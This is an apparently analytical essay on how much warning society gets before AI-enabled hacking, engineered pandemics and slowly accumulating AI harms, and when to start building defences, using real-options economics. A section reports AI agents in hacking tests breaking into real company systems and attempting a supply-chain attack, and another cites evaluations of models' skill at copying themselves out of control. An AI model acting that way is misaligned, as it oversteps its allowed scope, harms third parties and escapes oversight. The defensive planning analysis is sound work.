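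Meserole's other evidence is a series of flaws that AI found in real software. An AI agent found one in the database program SQLite in 2024. Researchers at Berkeley found 15 in various programs in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that summer. These cases show that defenders had nearly two years' notice that AI could find flaws, but they can't show whether progress was smooth, because the teams searched different programs and presumably spent different amounts. The Forum's members, including Anthropic and OpenAI, might prefer the public not to think their products came as a surprise. But Anthropic itself had advertised "a leap in these cyber skills", so Meserole was contradicting one of the Forum's own members.

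Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) settles part of the dispute by separating the skill of finding a flaw from the skill of building an attack that uses it. Epoch combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure attack-building, into one scale. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people who saw no difference between the two models were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

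The evidence is less clear for finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model might also have found many more flaws with that much funding. Meserole therefore has good reason to say that AI's ability to find flaws was no surprise, and Epoch has good evidence that the ability to build attacks arrived early.

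In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi doesn't think Mythos Preview broke the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but he regards the renewed ability to build larger models as a break in itself. If he is right, a defender who had tracked the size of training runs as well as test scores might have had some warning.

Anyone extending Epoch's trend would have expected attacks as good as Mythos Preview's in about November 2026, seven months later than they came. Seven months is long compared with the other times in this field, and it is as long as the highest current estimates of the open-weight lag. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as extend trends, and warns that yearly assessments could be too slow.

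### What doubling does to an epidemic

For contagious diseases, the speed of onset depends mainly on how quickly cases double. If an outbreak starts with N₀ cases and doubles every d days, the number of cases after t days is:

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

The table starts with 100 cases and assumes that nothing slows the outbreak down.

| Day | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 10 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
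| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 3,200 | about 570 |
| 50 | about 102,000 | 3,200 |
| 75 | about 3.3 million | about 18,000 |
| 100 | about 105 million | about 102,000 |

Halving the outbreak's doubling time multiplies the cases on day 100 by 1,024. A vaccine that met the 100 Days Mission's target would arrive in time to protect almost everybody from the slower outbreak. In the faster one, it would arrive after about 105 million infections, and most of the doses would still have to be made.

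No real outbreak grows like this for long, because people become immune or start avoiding each other. But the faster column isn't absurd. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Omicron variant of Covid-19 infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of being sequenced. It compares this with the American government's "moonshot" goal of making a vaccine widely available within 130 days.

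The same formula gives the time gained by detecting an outbreak early. Detection at 100 cases instead of 10,000 gains 6.6 doublings, which is 66 days if cases double every ten days but only 33 if they double every five. Better surveillance therefore gains the least time against the fastest outbreaks. Slowing the spread gains more time. If masks and distancing stretched the doubling time from five days to ten, the outbreak would take 200 days instead of 100 to reach 105 million cases.

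A deliberate attack could start in several places at once. Under the formula, if cases double every five days, an outbreak that starts with ten times as many cases reaches any later total only 17 days sooner. Gopal and colleagues expect a larger difference, because an attacker could choose busy airports and release several viruses together. Health officials would then have to contain many outbreaks at the same time, which the formula doesn't account for.

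### Open and silent outbreaks

Gopal and colleagues describe two kinds of catastrophic pandemic. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, a deadly virus makes people ill soon after infection, so the outbreak is soon noticed, but the warning time is very short. Essential workers might die or stay at home to protect their families, and supplies of food, water and power could fail. In a "Stealth" pandemic, a virus spreads as easily as Covid-19 but, like HIV, causes few or no symptoms until years later. By the time doctors saw the first serious cases, most people in the world might already be infected.

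No known virus combines HIV's long delay before illness with Covid-19's speed of spread, and Gopal and colleagues think nature is extremely unlikely to produce either kind of pandemic. They worry more about one caused by a weapons programme or a terrorist. They estimated the probability of such attacks by judgement, because no comparable attack has happened.

Smaller silent outbreaks happen. In 2022 a young adult in New York State was hospitalised with paralysis caused by polio. *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance* assumes that this kind of polio paralyses about one in 2,000 unvaccinated people it infects, so a single paralysed patient suggests many unnoticed infections. Sewage tests then found the virus in several communities, although nobody else had developed paralysis by October 2024. At a rate of one in 2,000, an outbreak that infected 4,600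 unvaccinated people would still have a 10% chance of paralysing no one, so doctors who waited for a paralysed patient could miss it.

Testing sewage can warn of an outbreak when hospitals can't. *Monitoring an Emergent Pathogen at Low Incidence in Wastewater Using qPCR* notes that sewage tests for polio prompted public health measures in Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. Those tests looked for a known virus, and laboratories would need untargeted sequencing to find an unknown one.

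In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) claims that untargeted sequencing can reliably detect every biological threat that spreads exponentially. This means sampling sewage repeatedly, especially from aircraft and airports, and looking for any genetic fragment that is becoming more common at a steady rate, without needing to know what the fragment does. *Revealing the hidden burden*, a review of sewage monitoring, agrees that untargeted sequencing can find viruses nobody was looking for, but says it is uncertain whether many of them cause disease.

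Human viruses are hard to detect in sewage because they make up very little of it. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a 2023 study that could assign fewer than 0.6% of its sequences to viruses, even after removing solids and bacteria. Most of the viruses that such studies find infect bacteria or plants. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* found untargeted sequencing too insensitive for tracking strains of human viruses. Capturing the genetic material of respiratory viruses before sequencing worked much better, but that requires knowing roughly which viruses to look for.

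These results weaken Esvelt's claim but don't refute it. Tracking strains requires much more of a virus's genome than detecting that something is growing. Poor sensitivity also matters less when the target keeps doubling. A method ten times less sensitive detects the virus 3.3 doublings later, which is 17 days if it doubles every five days and 33 days if it doubles every ten. Laboratories can make up some of this delay by reading more sequences, at a higher cost.

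Sequencing adds more warning when people take longer to fall ill. If a virus spreads openly, sequencing might detect it a few weeks before hospitals do, at best. If a silent virus caused illness three years after infection and sequencing found it after four months, the warning time before serious illness would rise from almost nothing to 32 months. Researchers could use those months to look for a treatment. Preventing infections would be much harder, since a virus that doubled every five days could have reached most people by the time it was found.

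Somebody would also have to act on the finding. Harmless viruses spread exponentially too, so scientists would first have to work out whether this one was dangerous. Gopal and colleagues think an engineered virus would very probably show obvious signs of tampering, and that an attacker who tried to hide them would probably fail. They want governments to recruit respected experts in advance who could assess the virus within days. They are much less confident about politicians, who would have to order expensive and unpopular measures before anyone was in hospital or had died.

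### When the public gets no warning

Some harm occurs before the public has any warning. In July 2026, during an OpenAI hacking test, AI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

Hugging Face had no warning time, though people can disagree about whether a break-in at one company counts as serious harm. The company couldn't have prepared by reading the test results, because the attack happened during the test. Toner's adaptation buffer didn't help either, because the harm began while OpenAI was still finding out what its agents could do.

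The incident wasn't unique. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. Defenders get much of their warning from these tests, so stopping them would also do harm. Developers and institutes can reduce the risk by isolating the tests better, and AISI has announced changes to its own security. Everyone else has to rely on defences already in place.

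### Threats that build up slowly

Fraud, mass persuasion, the loss of entry-level jobs and a gradual loss of human control over AI could all do great harm without a single dramatic event. Their warning times are long, possibly many years, but there is no obvious point at which to start work on countermeasures.

Fraud is one of the better-documented threats over the long term. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2024. They grew by about 145% in the two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and by about 61% in the two years after, so growth in reported losses slowed as chatbots came into wide use.

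AI may still have had an effect. Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, many never report their losses, and the total also depends on things like the popularity of cryptocurrency. Without AI, it might have grown even more slowly. But a government that waited for the effect to stand out in the total could wait a long time. If losses normally differ from their trend by up to 15% and AI adds 5% a year, AI's contribution would take about three years to exceed the normal variation, and longer to convince a sceptic.

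AISI tests AI models for some of the skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers without permission, which could help them escape human control. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests are simplified, and AISI had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously. The results therefore show that models are getting better at these skills, but not that anyone is losing control of the models. They also do not establish the success rate at which a defence becomes necessary.

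People could also lose control gradually, through ordinary decisions. AISI has found that people increasingly trust AI agents with high-stakes tasks, such as transferring assets. A company that hands over such a task may save money and still be able to take the task back. But if thousands of companies do the same and let the staff who understood the work leave, taking it back becomes much harder, even though no single company's decision caused the problem.

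AI's effect on entry-level work is difficult to track for a similar reason. The best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. Tasks of that length make up much of a junior programmer's work, but firms may respond to the improvement by hiring fewer juniors, giving them harder work or producing more software. Interest rates and changes in demand also affect hiring, so economists would disagree about the cause of even a clear fall.

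Persuasion may be the hardest of the four to measure. AISI reports that models have become more persuasive and that more people use them to research political issues. But many factors affect an election result, and nobody can rerun an election without chatbots to isolate their effect. A campaign could change the result by moving 1% of voters, a shift too small for an opinion poll to detect.

For all four threats, the time people take to recognise the problem can use up the warning. If R is the time from the first signal to the decision to act, L the lead time and W the warning time, the period of harm without a defence is:

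max(0, R + L − W)

Even with eight years' warning of a threat, a defence that takes two years to build will arrive a year late if people spend the first seven years arguing about whether the threat is real. Halving the build time would get the defence ready just in time, and so would agreeing a year earlier.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies a similar distinction to risks that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. She calls a risk *decisive* if the catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by an AI system far more capable than people. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. These harms interact and weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

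On this account, an accumulative catastrophe could look sudden to anyone who watched only its last stage. A cyberattack on the power grid might seem to be the cause, when the real change was that people no longer trusted official instructions and utilities no longer had enough skilled staff to restart the grid by hand. The warning time would be hours if planners counted from the attack, but years if they counted from the first signs of weakness and recognised that those signs were connected.

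One objection to the theory that harms from AI could add up to a collapse is that almost any social problem involving AI could be a step towards one, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Societies also repair damage as it happens, and many harms last for decades without adding up to a collapse. For example, banks change their procedures after a wave of fraud, and road deaths eventually fell although the number of cars kept rising.

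The objection is strongest against a simple list of harms, and weaker against an account that states how fast damage accumulates and how fast society repairs it. Suppose society can withstand 100 units of damage and repairs 20% of the existing damage each year. If AI adds 10 units a year, the total levels off at 50 and society does not collapse. If AI adds 25 units a year, the total heads towards 125 and passes 100 in the eighth year. A critic and a supporter of Kasirzadeh's view could accept the same list of harms and still disagree about which case applies. Nobody has measured either rate for something as broad as public trust, so for now the disagreement rests largely on judgement about how well societies recover.

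## When does a long lead time remove the value of waiting?

Waiting for a reliable signal can save the cost of an unneeded defence, but if the threat arrives before the defence is ready, the defence cannot prevent the harm done in the meantime. Four numbers are enough for a first estimate of whether that harm would outweigh the saving.

### A rule for one threat

Let p be the probability that a threat is real, C the cost of a tailored defence against it, and h the harm that the defence would prevent each month. G is the gap if work begins only when the signal arrives.

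Starting now costs C whether or not the threat is real. Assume for the moment that the defence is then ready in time. Waiting costs nothing if the threat isn't real. If it is real, the planner still has to pay for the defence, and people also suffer G months of harm. The average cost of waiting is therefore:

p(C + h × G)

This is less than C only while the gap is short enough:

G < C(1 − p) / (p × h)

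If a defence costs $500 million, the threat has a one in ten chance of being real, and the harm would be $2 billion a month, the longest gap the planner can accept is (500 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 2,000), or 2.25 months. A quicker method is to note that the defence costs as much as a quarter of a month's harm, then multiply that quarter-month by nine because the odds against the threat are nine to one.

The table applies the rule to three defences, each with five months' warning.

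| Lead time | Gap | Cost of starting now | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 days (3.3 months) | None | $500 million | $50 million | Wait |
| Seven months | Two months | $500 million | $450 million | Wait |
| Ten months | Five months | $500 million | $1,050 million | Start now |

For the 100-day defence, waiting saves $450 million on average and lets no harm through. For the ten-month defence, waiting costs more than twice as much as starting now. Waiting would make the seven-month defence two months late, but it is still slightly cheaper than starting now, because nine times out of ten the threat isn't real and the planner keeps the $500 million. A gap therefore does not by itself justify an early start.

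In the formula, h includes only the harm that this defence would prevent. If masks or network segmentation already stop half of the harm, h falls to $1 billion a month and the limit doubles to 4.5 months. The ten-month defence would then be barely worth starting early.

The rule also assumes that the signal is reliable, so that the planner never responds to a false alarm.

### When the warning time is uncertain

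Nobody knows a threat's warning time exactly, and using the average can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a defence takes six months to build. If the threat is certain to give six months' warning, there is no gap between its arrival and the defence being ready. If it is equally likely to give one month or 11, the average warning is still six months, but the gap is either five months or zero, which averages 2.5 months. The five extra months of warning in one case don't offset the five missing months in the other, because the gap can't fall below zero.

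| Warning time | Average warning | Average gap | Average cost of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months for certain | Six months | None | $50 million |
| Four or eight months, equally likely | Six months | One month | $250 million |
| One or 11 months, equally likely | Six months | 2.5 months | $550 million |

With the same costs and probabilities as before, the planner should wait in the first two cases and start now in the last. The average warning time is the same in all three, so the uncertainty alone changes the decision.

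Uncertainty has this effect only when the lead time falls inside the range of possible warning times. A defence that took 12 months would leave an average gap of six months in every row of the table, because it would be late even with the longest warning. One that took three weeks would be on time in every row. A better estimate of the warning time therefore helps planners most when the warning time is close to the lead time. For example, narrowing AISI's range of four to seven months for open-weight hacking models would help a great deal in planning a six-month defence but hardly at all in planning a two-year one, which would be late anywhere in that range.

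The average gap can still understate the danger if the threats with the least warning also do the most damage. Suppose the threat with one month's warning would cost $3 billion a month and the one with 11 months' warning would cost $1 billion a month. The average is still $2 billion a month, but all the unprevented harm now comes from the more costly threat, so the average cost of waiting rises from $550 million to $800 million.

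Lead times are also uncertain, and they tend to be longer than planned. Jeon and Nishihara (2025), in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, give the example of Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish nuclear reactor that engineers began building in 2005, expected to finish in 2009, and finished in 2022. A planner who treats the official schedule as the average lead time will usually underestimate the gap.

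### Growing harm, poor fit and the price of money

The formula assumes that harm continues at a steady rate, but many threats grow. More generally, the planner should wait only if the total harm during the gap is less than C(1 − p)/p, which is $4.5 billion in the example.

If the harm is $500 million in the first month and doubles every month, the total reaches $4.5 billion after about 3.25 months. This limit is longer than the 2.25 months for steady harm of $2 billion a month because the harm starts lower. If the harm starts at $2 billion and doubles every month, the limit falls to about 1.6 months. In both doubling cases, a wrong estimate of the gap costs more than it would with steady harm. Over a five-month gap, steady harm totals $10 billion, harm that starts at $500 million and doubles totals $15.5 billion, and harm that starts at $2 billion and doubles totals $62 billion.

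The rule can also allow for the risk that a defence built early fits the threat poorly. Let f be the probability that an early defence fits the real threat, and assume that if it doesn't, the planner learns this only from the signal and has to start again. An early start then helps only if the threat is real and the defence fits, so p × f replaces p in the rule:

G < C(1 − pf) / (p × f × h)

If the early defence has a 50% chance of fitting, the limit rises from 2.25 months to 4.75 months. The ten-month defence is still just worth starting now, because its five-month gap is slightly above that limit. If the chance of fitting is below 48%, the planner should wait. But an early attempt that doesn't fit is rarely a complete waste, because some of the work can often be reused. The developers of the Bundibugyo vaccines reused designs and laboratory tests from work on related viruses, and any such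 saving lowers the limit again.

Interest makes little difference over a few months. At 5% a year, putting off a payment of $500 million saves only about $2 million a month. Interest matters more for a threat that could come in any year for decades. Delaying the defence by a year would save $25 million in interest but expose people to an extra $10 billion of harm if the threat came that year. Delay is then worthwhile only if the annual probability of the threat is below 0.25%, or one in 400. If keeping the defence ready also costs $50 million a year, this threshold rises to 0.75%.

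### How much time is left

If the warning time is at least as long as the lead time, waiting causes no additional harm, so even a very damaging threat doesn't justify an early start. This holds only if the planner is sure of both times and ready to act on the signal.

If the warning time is shorter than the lead time, waiting leaves a gap before the countermeasure is ready. In the example, each month of that gap costs $200 million on average (a tenth of $2 billion), while waiting saves $450 million on average (nine-tenths of $500 million). A gap of 2.25 months therefore cancels the saving.

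Sometimes so little time is left that even a defence started today would be late. Suppose that the signal will arrive in two months if the threat is real, and that serious harm will begin five months after that. A ten-month defence would be three months late if started now and five months late if started at the signal. Starting now prevents only two months of harm, worth $400 million on average, and wastes $450 million on average. The planner should wait for the signal, even though the five-month gap is far above the limit. In this example, an early start has to prevent at least 2.25 months of harm to pay for itself, whether or not it closes the gap.

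A defence may also arrive after all the harm is over. If a wave of attacks lasts only three months and the defence is five months late, building it prevents none of that wave's harm, whether or not work starts early. It might still help against a second wave.

In such cases the money may do more good in a broad defence. For example, a broad defence might cost $500 million, be ready within seven months and prevent a quarter of the harm during the five-month gap. Against this single threat it would prevent $250 million of harm on average, so it wouldn't be worth its price. But if it worked equally well against five other threats of the same size and probability, it would prevent $1.5 billion in total on average. The case for the broad defence depends on how many threats it covers, which its supporters have an incentive to exaggerate.

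### Why economists usually advise waiting

Economists began studying a similar choice for companies in the 1970s and 1980s. A company that builds a factory can't get most of the money back if demand disappoints, but it can often delay building. Economists call the right to invest later a *real option*, by analogy with a financial option to buy shares. According to *Investment and Abandonment Under Economic and Implementation Uncertainty* (Tsekrekos, 2002), every project competes with the same project started later, and the option value of waiting is the difference in value between the two.

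A company might be deciding whether to build a factory that costs $100 million and has an even chance of being worth $180 million or $60 million. Building it now brings an average profit of $20 million. If the company can find out next year which value is right, it can wait and build only in the good case, making $80 million half the time, or $40 million on average. (This ignores interest and the profit lost during the year.) If the two values were $200 million and $40 million, building now would still bring an average of $20 million, but waiting would bring $50 million. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, which is the standard advice in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*.

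A company that waits to invest gains only by avoiding an investment it would have regretted, so possible good news doesn't affect the decision. The economist Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle". According to *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, investing at once makes sense only if the profits a company would earn during the delay are worth more than what it would save by paying later. The calculation for a threat that could come in any year has the same form, but with prevented harm in place of profit, and the "bad news" for a defence is that the threat isn't real.

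There is some evidence that companies behave as the theory predicts. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Leahy and Whited, 1996) found that American manufacturers invested less when uncertainty was greater. It found no sign that uncertainty encouraged investment through its effect on the return from additional equipment.

A long construction time can strengthen the case for waiting. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) models a company that must spend $6 million to build a factory and can spend at most $1 million a year, while the value of a finished factory changes unpredictably. If the company could build the factory at once, it should go ahead when a finished factory is worth $8.6 million. Because the work takes six years, it should wait until a finished factory is worth about $11 million. Doubling the yearly volatility of that value from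 20% to 40% raises the required value to $24.5 million.

This is partly because the company in Majd and Pindyck's model loses the factory's earnings throughout construction, so a long build makes the project less valuable. The company can also stop at any point without penalty and resume later, so each payment buys only the right to make the next one.

### How a delay can reverse the advice

Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange reached a different conclusion in their 1996 paper *Investment Lags*. The company in their model also has to wait for its project to be ready, but it can abandon the project if conditions become poor. They found that greater uncertainty about demand can make such a company invest sooner.

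*Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, by Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda, explains why a long lead time can remove the value of waiting. Without a construction delay, a company that waits gives up today's profit, which it already knows. With a six-year delay, it gives up a profit six years from now, which could be very large. Suppose this future profit is equally likely to be a $40 million gain or a $20 million loss. The average is $10 million, but a company that can abandon the project would avoid the loss, raising its average to $20 million. A wider range of outcomes raises that figure further, so waiting costs more. Uncertainty also increases the usual benefit of waiting, so the overall effect depends on whether the cost or the benefit rises more.

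Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, adapted Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it has an exact solution. Uncertainty always discourages investment when the delay is short, but when the delay is long enough, more uncertainty encourages investment over some range, which widens as the delay grows. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, which analyses the same model, describes the pattern as an upside-down U, in which the profit a company requires before it invests first rises and then falls as uncertainty increases.

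*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity supplier whose problem is closer to that of defence. The supplier has to meet demand it can't predict. It tries to keep its total costs down rather than catch a good price, and those costs include a penalty for every unit of demand it can't meet, much as a defender tries to limit spending and harm together. When a power station takes one year to build, more uncertainty makes the supplier wait longer. When it takes eight years, more uncertainty has much less effect, and for plausible numbers it makes the supplier build slightly earlier.

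The result doesn't depend on being able to abandon a project, because this supplier can't abandon a power station once work has begun. But demand for electricity grows on average in the model, so every power station is eventually needed, whereas a defence is never needed if the threat never comes. The model is therefore a better guide to when to build a defence against a threat that is clearly growing, such as AI-assisted hacking, than against one that may not exist.

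Jeon and Nishihara show that a company should invest sooner when the building time is uncertain than when it is fixed at the same average, because income counts for less the later it comes. If income loses 10% of its value for each year of delay, compounded continuously, a project that takes exactly five years keeps 61% of the value it would have if it were ready at once. A project that is equally likely to take one year or nine keeps 66% on average, as much as one that takes exactly 4.2 years.

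Uncertainty about building time is bad for a defender. If the threat gives six months' warning and the defence is equally likely to take two months or ten, the defender is unprotected for two months on average, compared with zero if the defence always took six. This is because finishing four months early prevents no extra harm to offset the harm from finishing four months late. A defender who can start early enough to allow for overruns therefore has reason to start sooner. The company in Jeon and Nishihara's model also starts sooner when building time is uncertain, but it does so because it gains from the uncertainty.

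A threat is often a single event at an unknown date. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda model a similar case, in which a company decides when to launch a product in a growing market that will start to decline at an unknown time, after two periods on average. In their example, raising the variance of that time from 5 to 40 brings the best launch date forward from 0.58 to 0.2 periods. The company launches earlier because the wider spread makes a decline less likely just after the planned launch. The best timing depends on the probability of the event in the period immediately ahead.

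A defender should look at the same probability but draw the opposite conclusion. The company fears that the event will come right after it invests, because the investment then loses its value, whereas a defence gains its value from the event. If new information makes an attack more likely in the next few months, the defender should hurry, even if the average expected date hasn't changed.

Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, find that the advantage of investing before a competitor can reduce or even eliminate the value of waiting. An attacker who may strike first is a little like such a competitor, but the formula already includes the damage as harm during the gap, so a planner shouldn't count it again. Competition can also delay investment. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, model a research race in which results arrive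 late. The competitors repeatedly pause their investment, but these pauses disappear when results arrive quickly enough. Governments that could each fund the same vaccine might similarly pause while waiting for one another's trial results.

### What doesn't carry over to defence

In most of these models, a company loses revenue by waiting, because a factory that opens a year early usually earns an extra year of income. A defence that is ready a year before the threat earns nothing in that year and may cost money to maintain, so a defender with enough warning loses nothing by waiting. Once the warning is too short, this can change abruptly, because each further month of delay adds a full month of harm.

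The freedom to abandon a project doesn't apply well to countermeasures either. The company in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model can abandon its project if the market falls, which limits its losses. A government can cancel a vaccine contract, but this doesn't limit the harm from an outbreak. Even companies seldom abandon a project once construction has begun. Jeon and Nishihara cite data on American commercial buildings in which developers dropped about a third of projects during planning but completed more than 99% of those that reached construction.

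The argument for starting early holds without either assumption because a gap can't be negative. A wider range of outcomes helps Bar-Ilan and Strange's company because it can escape the worst ones, while a wider range of warning times hurts a defender who waits because extra warning doesn't make up for missing warning. In both cases, more uncertainty strengthens the reason not to wait. The models of companies show how this can happen, but a planner shouldn't take a number from them.

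The possibility of paying in stages applies much better here. Suppose the ten-month defence begins with four months of design and preparation that cost $50 million. If the planner pays for only this stage before the signal, the remaining lead time is six months and the gap is one month. The average cost is then $50 million plus a tenth of $2.45 billion, or $295 million, compared with $500 million for starting the whole defence now and $1,050 million for waiting.

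An early stage can also provide information that waiting can't. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguishes uncertainty about the price of labour and materials from technical uncertainty about how much time and effort a project will take. Only doing the work resolves technical uncertainty. A vaccine developer, for example, has to start work to find out whether a new design can be manufactured. Majd and Pindyck mention earlier research showing that a project can be worth starting even if it looks unprofitable as a whole, because the company learns from the first stages and can stop if the results are poor.

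### When both money and harm are irreversible

The idea that irreversible choices call for caution also has roots in environmental economics. Zeitouni and Freeman (1998), in *Options, quasi options, and the opportunity to develop a resource*, summarise 1974 papers by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately by Claude Henry. Suppose a developer wants to clear an old forest, and people will later learn more about what the forest is worth. Clearing it now makes that knowledge useless, because nobody can restore the forest within a reasonable time. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the possibility of learning more after an irreversible choice lowers the value of development, so society should develop more cautiously than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest.

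A planner who applies this argument to an early defence has to weigh irreversible spending against irreversible harm. The money spent on the defence can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait. But while waiting preserves the forest, delaying a defence may lead to deaths or stolen secrets, which can't be undone either, and that is a reason to start early.

The formula can compare the cost of the defence with the harm from the threat if the planner counts only the permanent part of each. Suppose the planner could cancel the defence after the threat proved unreal and recover half of the $500 million, perhaps by selling the factory or using it for another vaccine. Only $250 million would then be at risk, and the limit would fall from 2.25 months to just over one. If insurers can fully compensate the victims of a fraud, the lasting harm is smaller than the amount stolen and the limit is longer,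 but h should still include the cost of the compensation to whoever pays it.

Some defences also do irreversible harm. A weapon built as a precaution can start an arms race that doesn't stop when the original threat turns out not to exist. The planner should then add the expected harm to C, and the argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry again supports waiting.

### What if the numbers are guesses?

A fair objection is that nobody knows p or h, so a formula can make a guess look more exact than it is. Gopal and colleagues, for example, relied on judgement for their probability of a deliberate pandemic.

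A planner can calculate how probable the threat would have to be to justify starting now, then ask experts whether the actual probability is clearly above or below that figure, instead of asking them for an estimate. This break-even probability is C/(C + h × G). The table shows it for the ten-month defence, which costs $500 million and has a five-month gap.

| Harm prevented each month | Start now if the probability is above |
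| --- | --- |
| $200 million | 33% |
| $500 million | 17% |
| $1 billion | 9% |
| $2 billion | 4.8% |
| $5 billion | 2% |
| $10 billion | 1% |

If experts agree that the harm would be at least $2 billion a month and the probability at least 5%, they can disagree about everything else and still recommend starting now. If they put the harm between $1 billion and $5 billion a month and the probability between 2% and 20%, waiting is better at the low estimates and starting now is better at the high ones. The choice then depends on which estimates the planner uses, and it may be worth paying for a better estimate or a cheap first stage.

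If p is uncertain, the planner can use its average, because the average cost of waiting rises in direct proportion to p. For example, if p is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the planner can use 10%. But this works only if p and the harm are independent. If the more probable version of a threat is also the more harmful one, multiplying the average probability by the average harm understates the danger. Suppose the threat is equally likely to be a 1% chance of $500 million a month or a 19% chance of $3.5 billion a month. Multiplying the averages, 10% and $2 billion, gives an expected harm of $200 million a month, but the correct figure is $335 million.

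A very cautious planner might use the worst plausible estimates instead of the average, but it matters which estimates they choose. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, studies an investor who doesn't know the probabilities and assumes the least favourable ones. In her model, less certainty about the probabilities makes the investor invest sooner if there is no construction delay, but wait longer if the delay is long enough. Using her formula and example values with a five-year delay, an investor who knows the probabilities needs a payoff of about $142 million to justify spending $100 million, while one who is very unsure of them needs about $191 million.

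Delaney's investor waits because the worst case is a project that turns out to be worth little. A defender who fears that the defence won't work also has a reason to wait, or to test the design first. But the defender's worst case may instead be that the threat is real and very harmful, which is a reason to start. Two equally cautious officials can therefore give opposite advice, because one worries about wasting money on a useless defence and the other about having no defence.

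Break-even probabilities are least useful for extreme claims. If someone claims a threat could cost $10 trillion a month, a probability of one in 100,000 is enough to justify the $500 million defence, and nobody can tell from evidence whether the real probability is above or below that. People can also invent many such threats, and no government can afford a tailored defence against each, so planners have to compare the defences with one another as well as with doing nothing. They should give more weight to estimates based on tests or past cases than to those that depend on a guess that the harm would be enormous.

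## How early should the trigger for starting work be set?

A *trigger* is an observation, such as a test score or a new kind of attack, that planners choose in advance as their reason to start building a defence. An earlier trigger gives more warning but rests on weaker evidence, so planners will build more defences that nobody needs.

Suppose a defence costs $500 million and takes ten months to build, and a planner can choose between two triggers. The early trigger gives ten months' warning, but four in five of its alarms are false. The late one gives four months' warning, and only one in five of its alarms is false. If q is the share of alarms that are right, C the cost of the defence, h the harm it would prevent each month, L the lead time and W the warning time, the average cost for each real threat is:

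C/q + h × max(0, L − W)

| | Early trigger | Late trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defences started for each real threat | 5 | 1.25 |
| Cost of those defences | $2.5 billion | $625 million |
| Gap | None | Six months |
| Total if the harm is $2 billion a month | $2.5 billion | About $12.6 billion |
| Total if the harm is $200 million a month | $2.5 billion | About $1.8 billion |

The two triggers cost the same when the harm is about $310 million a month. Above that figure, the early trigger is cheaper even though most of its alarms are false. A trigger that gave 12 months' warning would only add false alarms, because 10 months is already enough to close the gap.

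A planner can also use both triggers, starting the first four months of design ($50 million, as before) at the early one and the rest at the late one. Spending then averages about $810 million per real threat, and the gap shrinks to two months. This is the cheapest of the three plans if the harm is between about $50 million and $840 million a month.

False alarms cause harm that doesn't appear in a defence budget. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions regulations that large companies can afford and startups can't, restrictions that stop people using AI for defence, and research that nobody carries out. These harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can count inventions that were never made.

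People may also stop believing the alarm. With the early trigger, there is about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) that the first five alarms will all be false, even if the trigger works as designed. If officials then take two months longer to respond to a real threat, the delay costs $4 billion at the higher rate of harm, more than all five defences combined. Planners should therefore announce the expected rate of false alarms before the first alarm.

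### Triggers based on a trend

A planner can start work before a dangerous capability appears if models are approaching it at a steady rate. The best-known trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a software task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, as Lyptus Research's hacking tests do. METR runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

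If the horizon doubles every d months, the time T until it grows from X₀ to a threshold X₁ is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left:

T = d × log₂(X₁/X₀)

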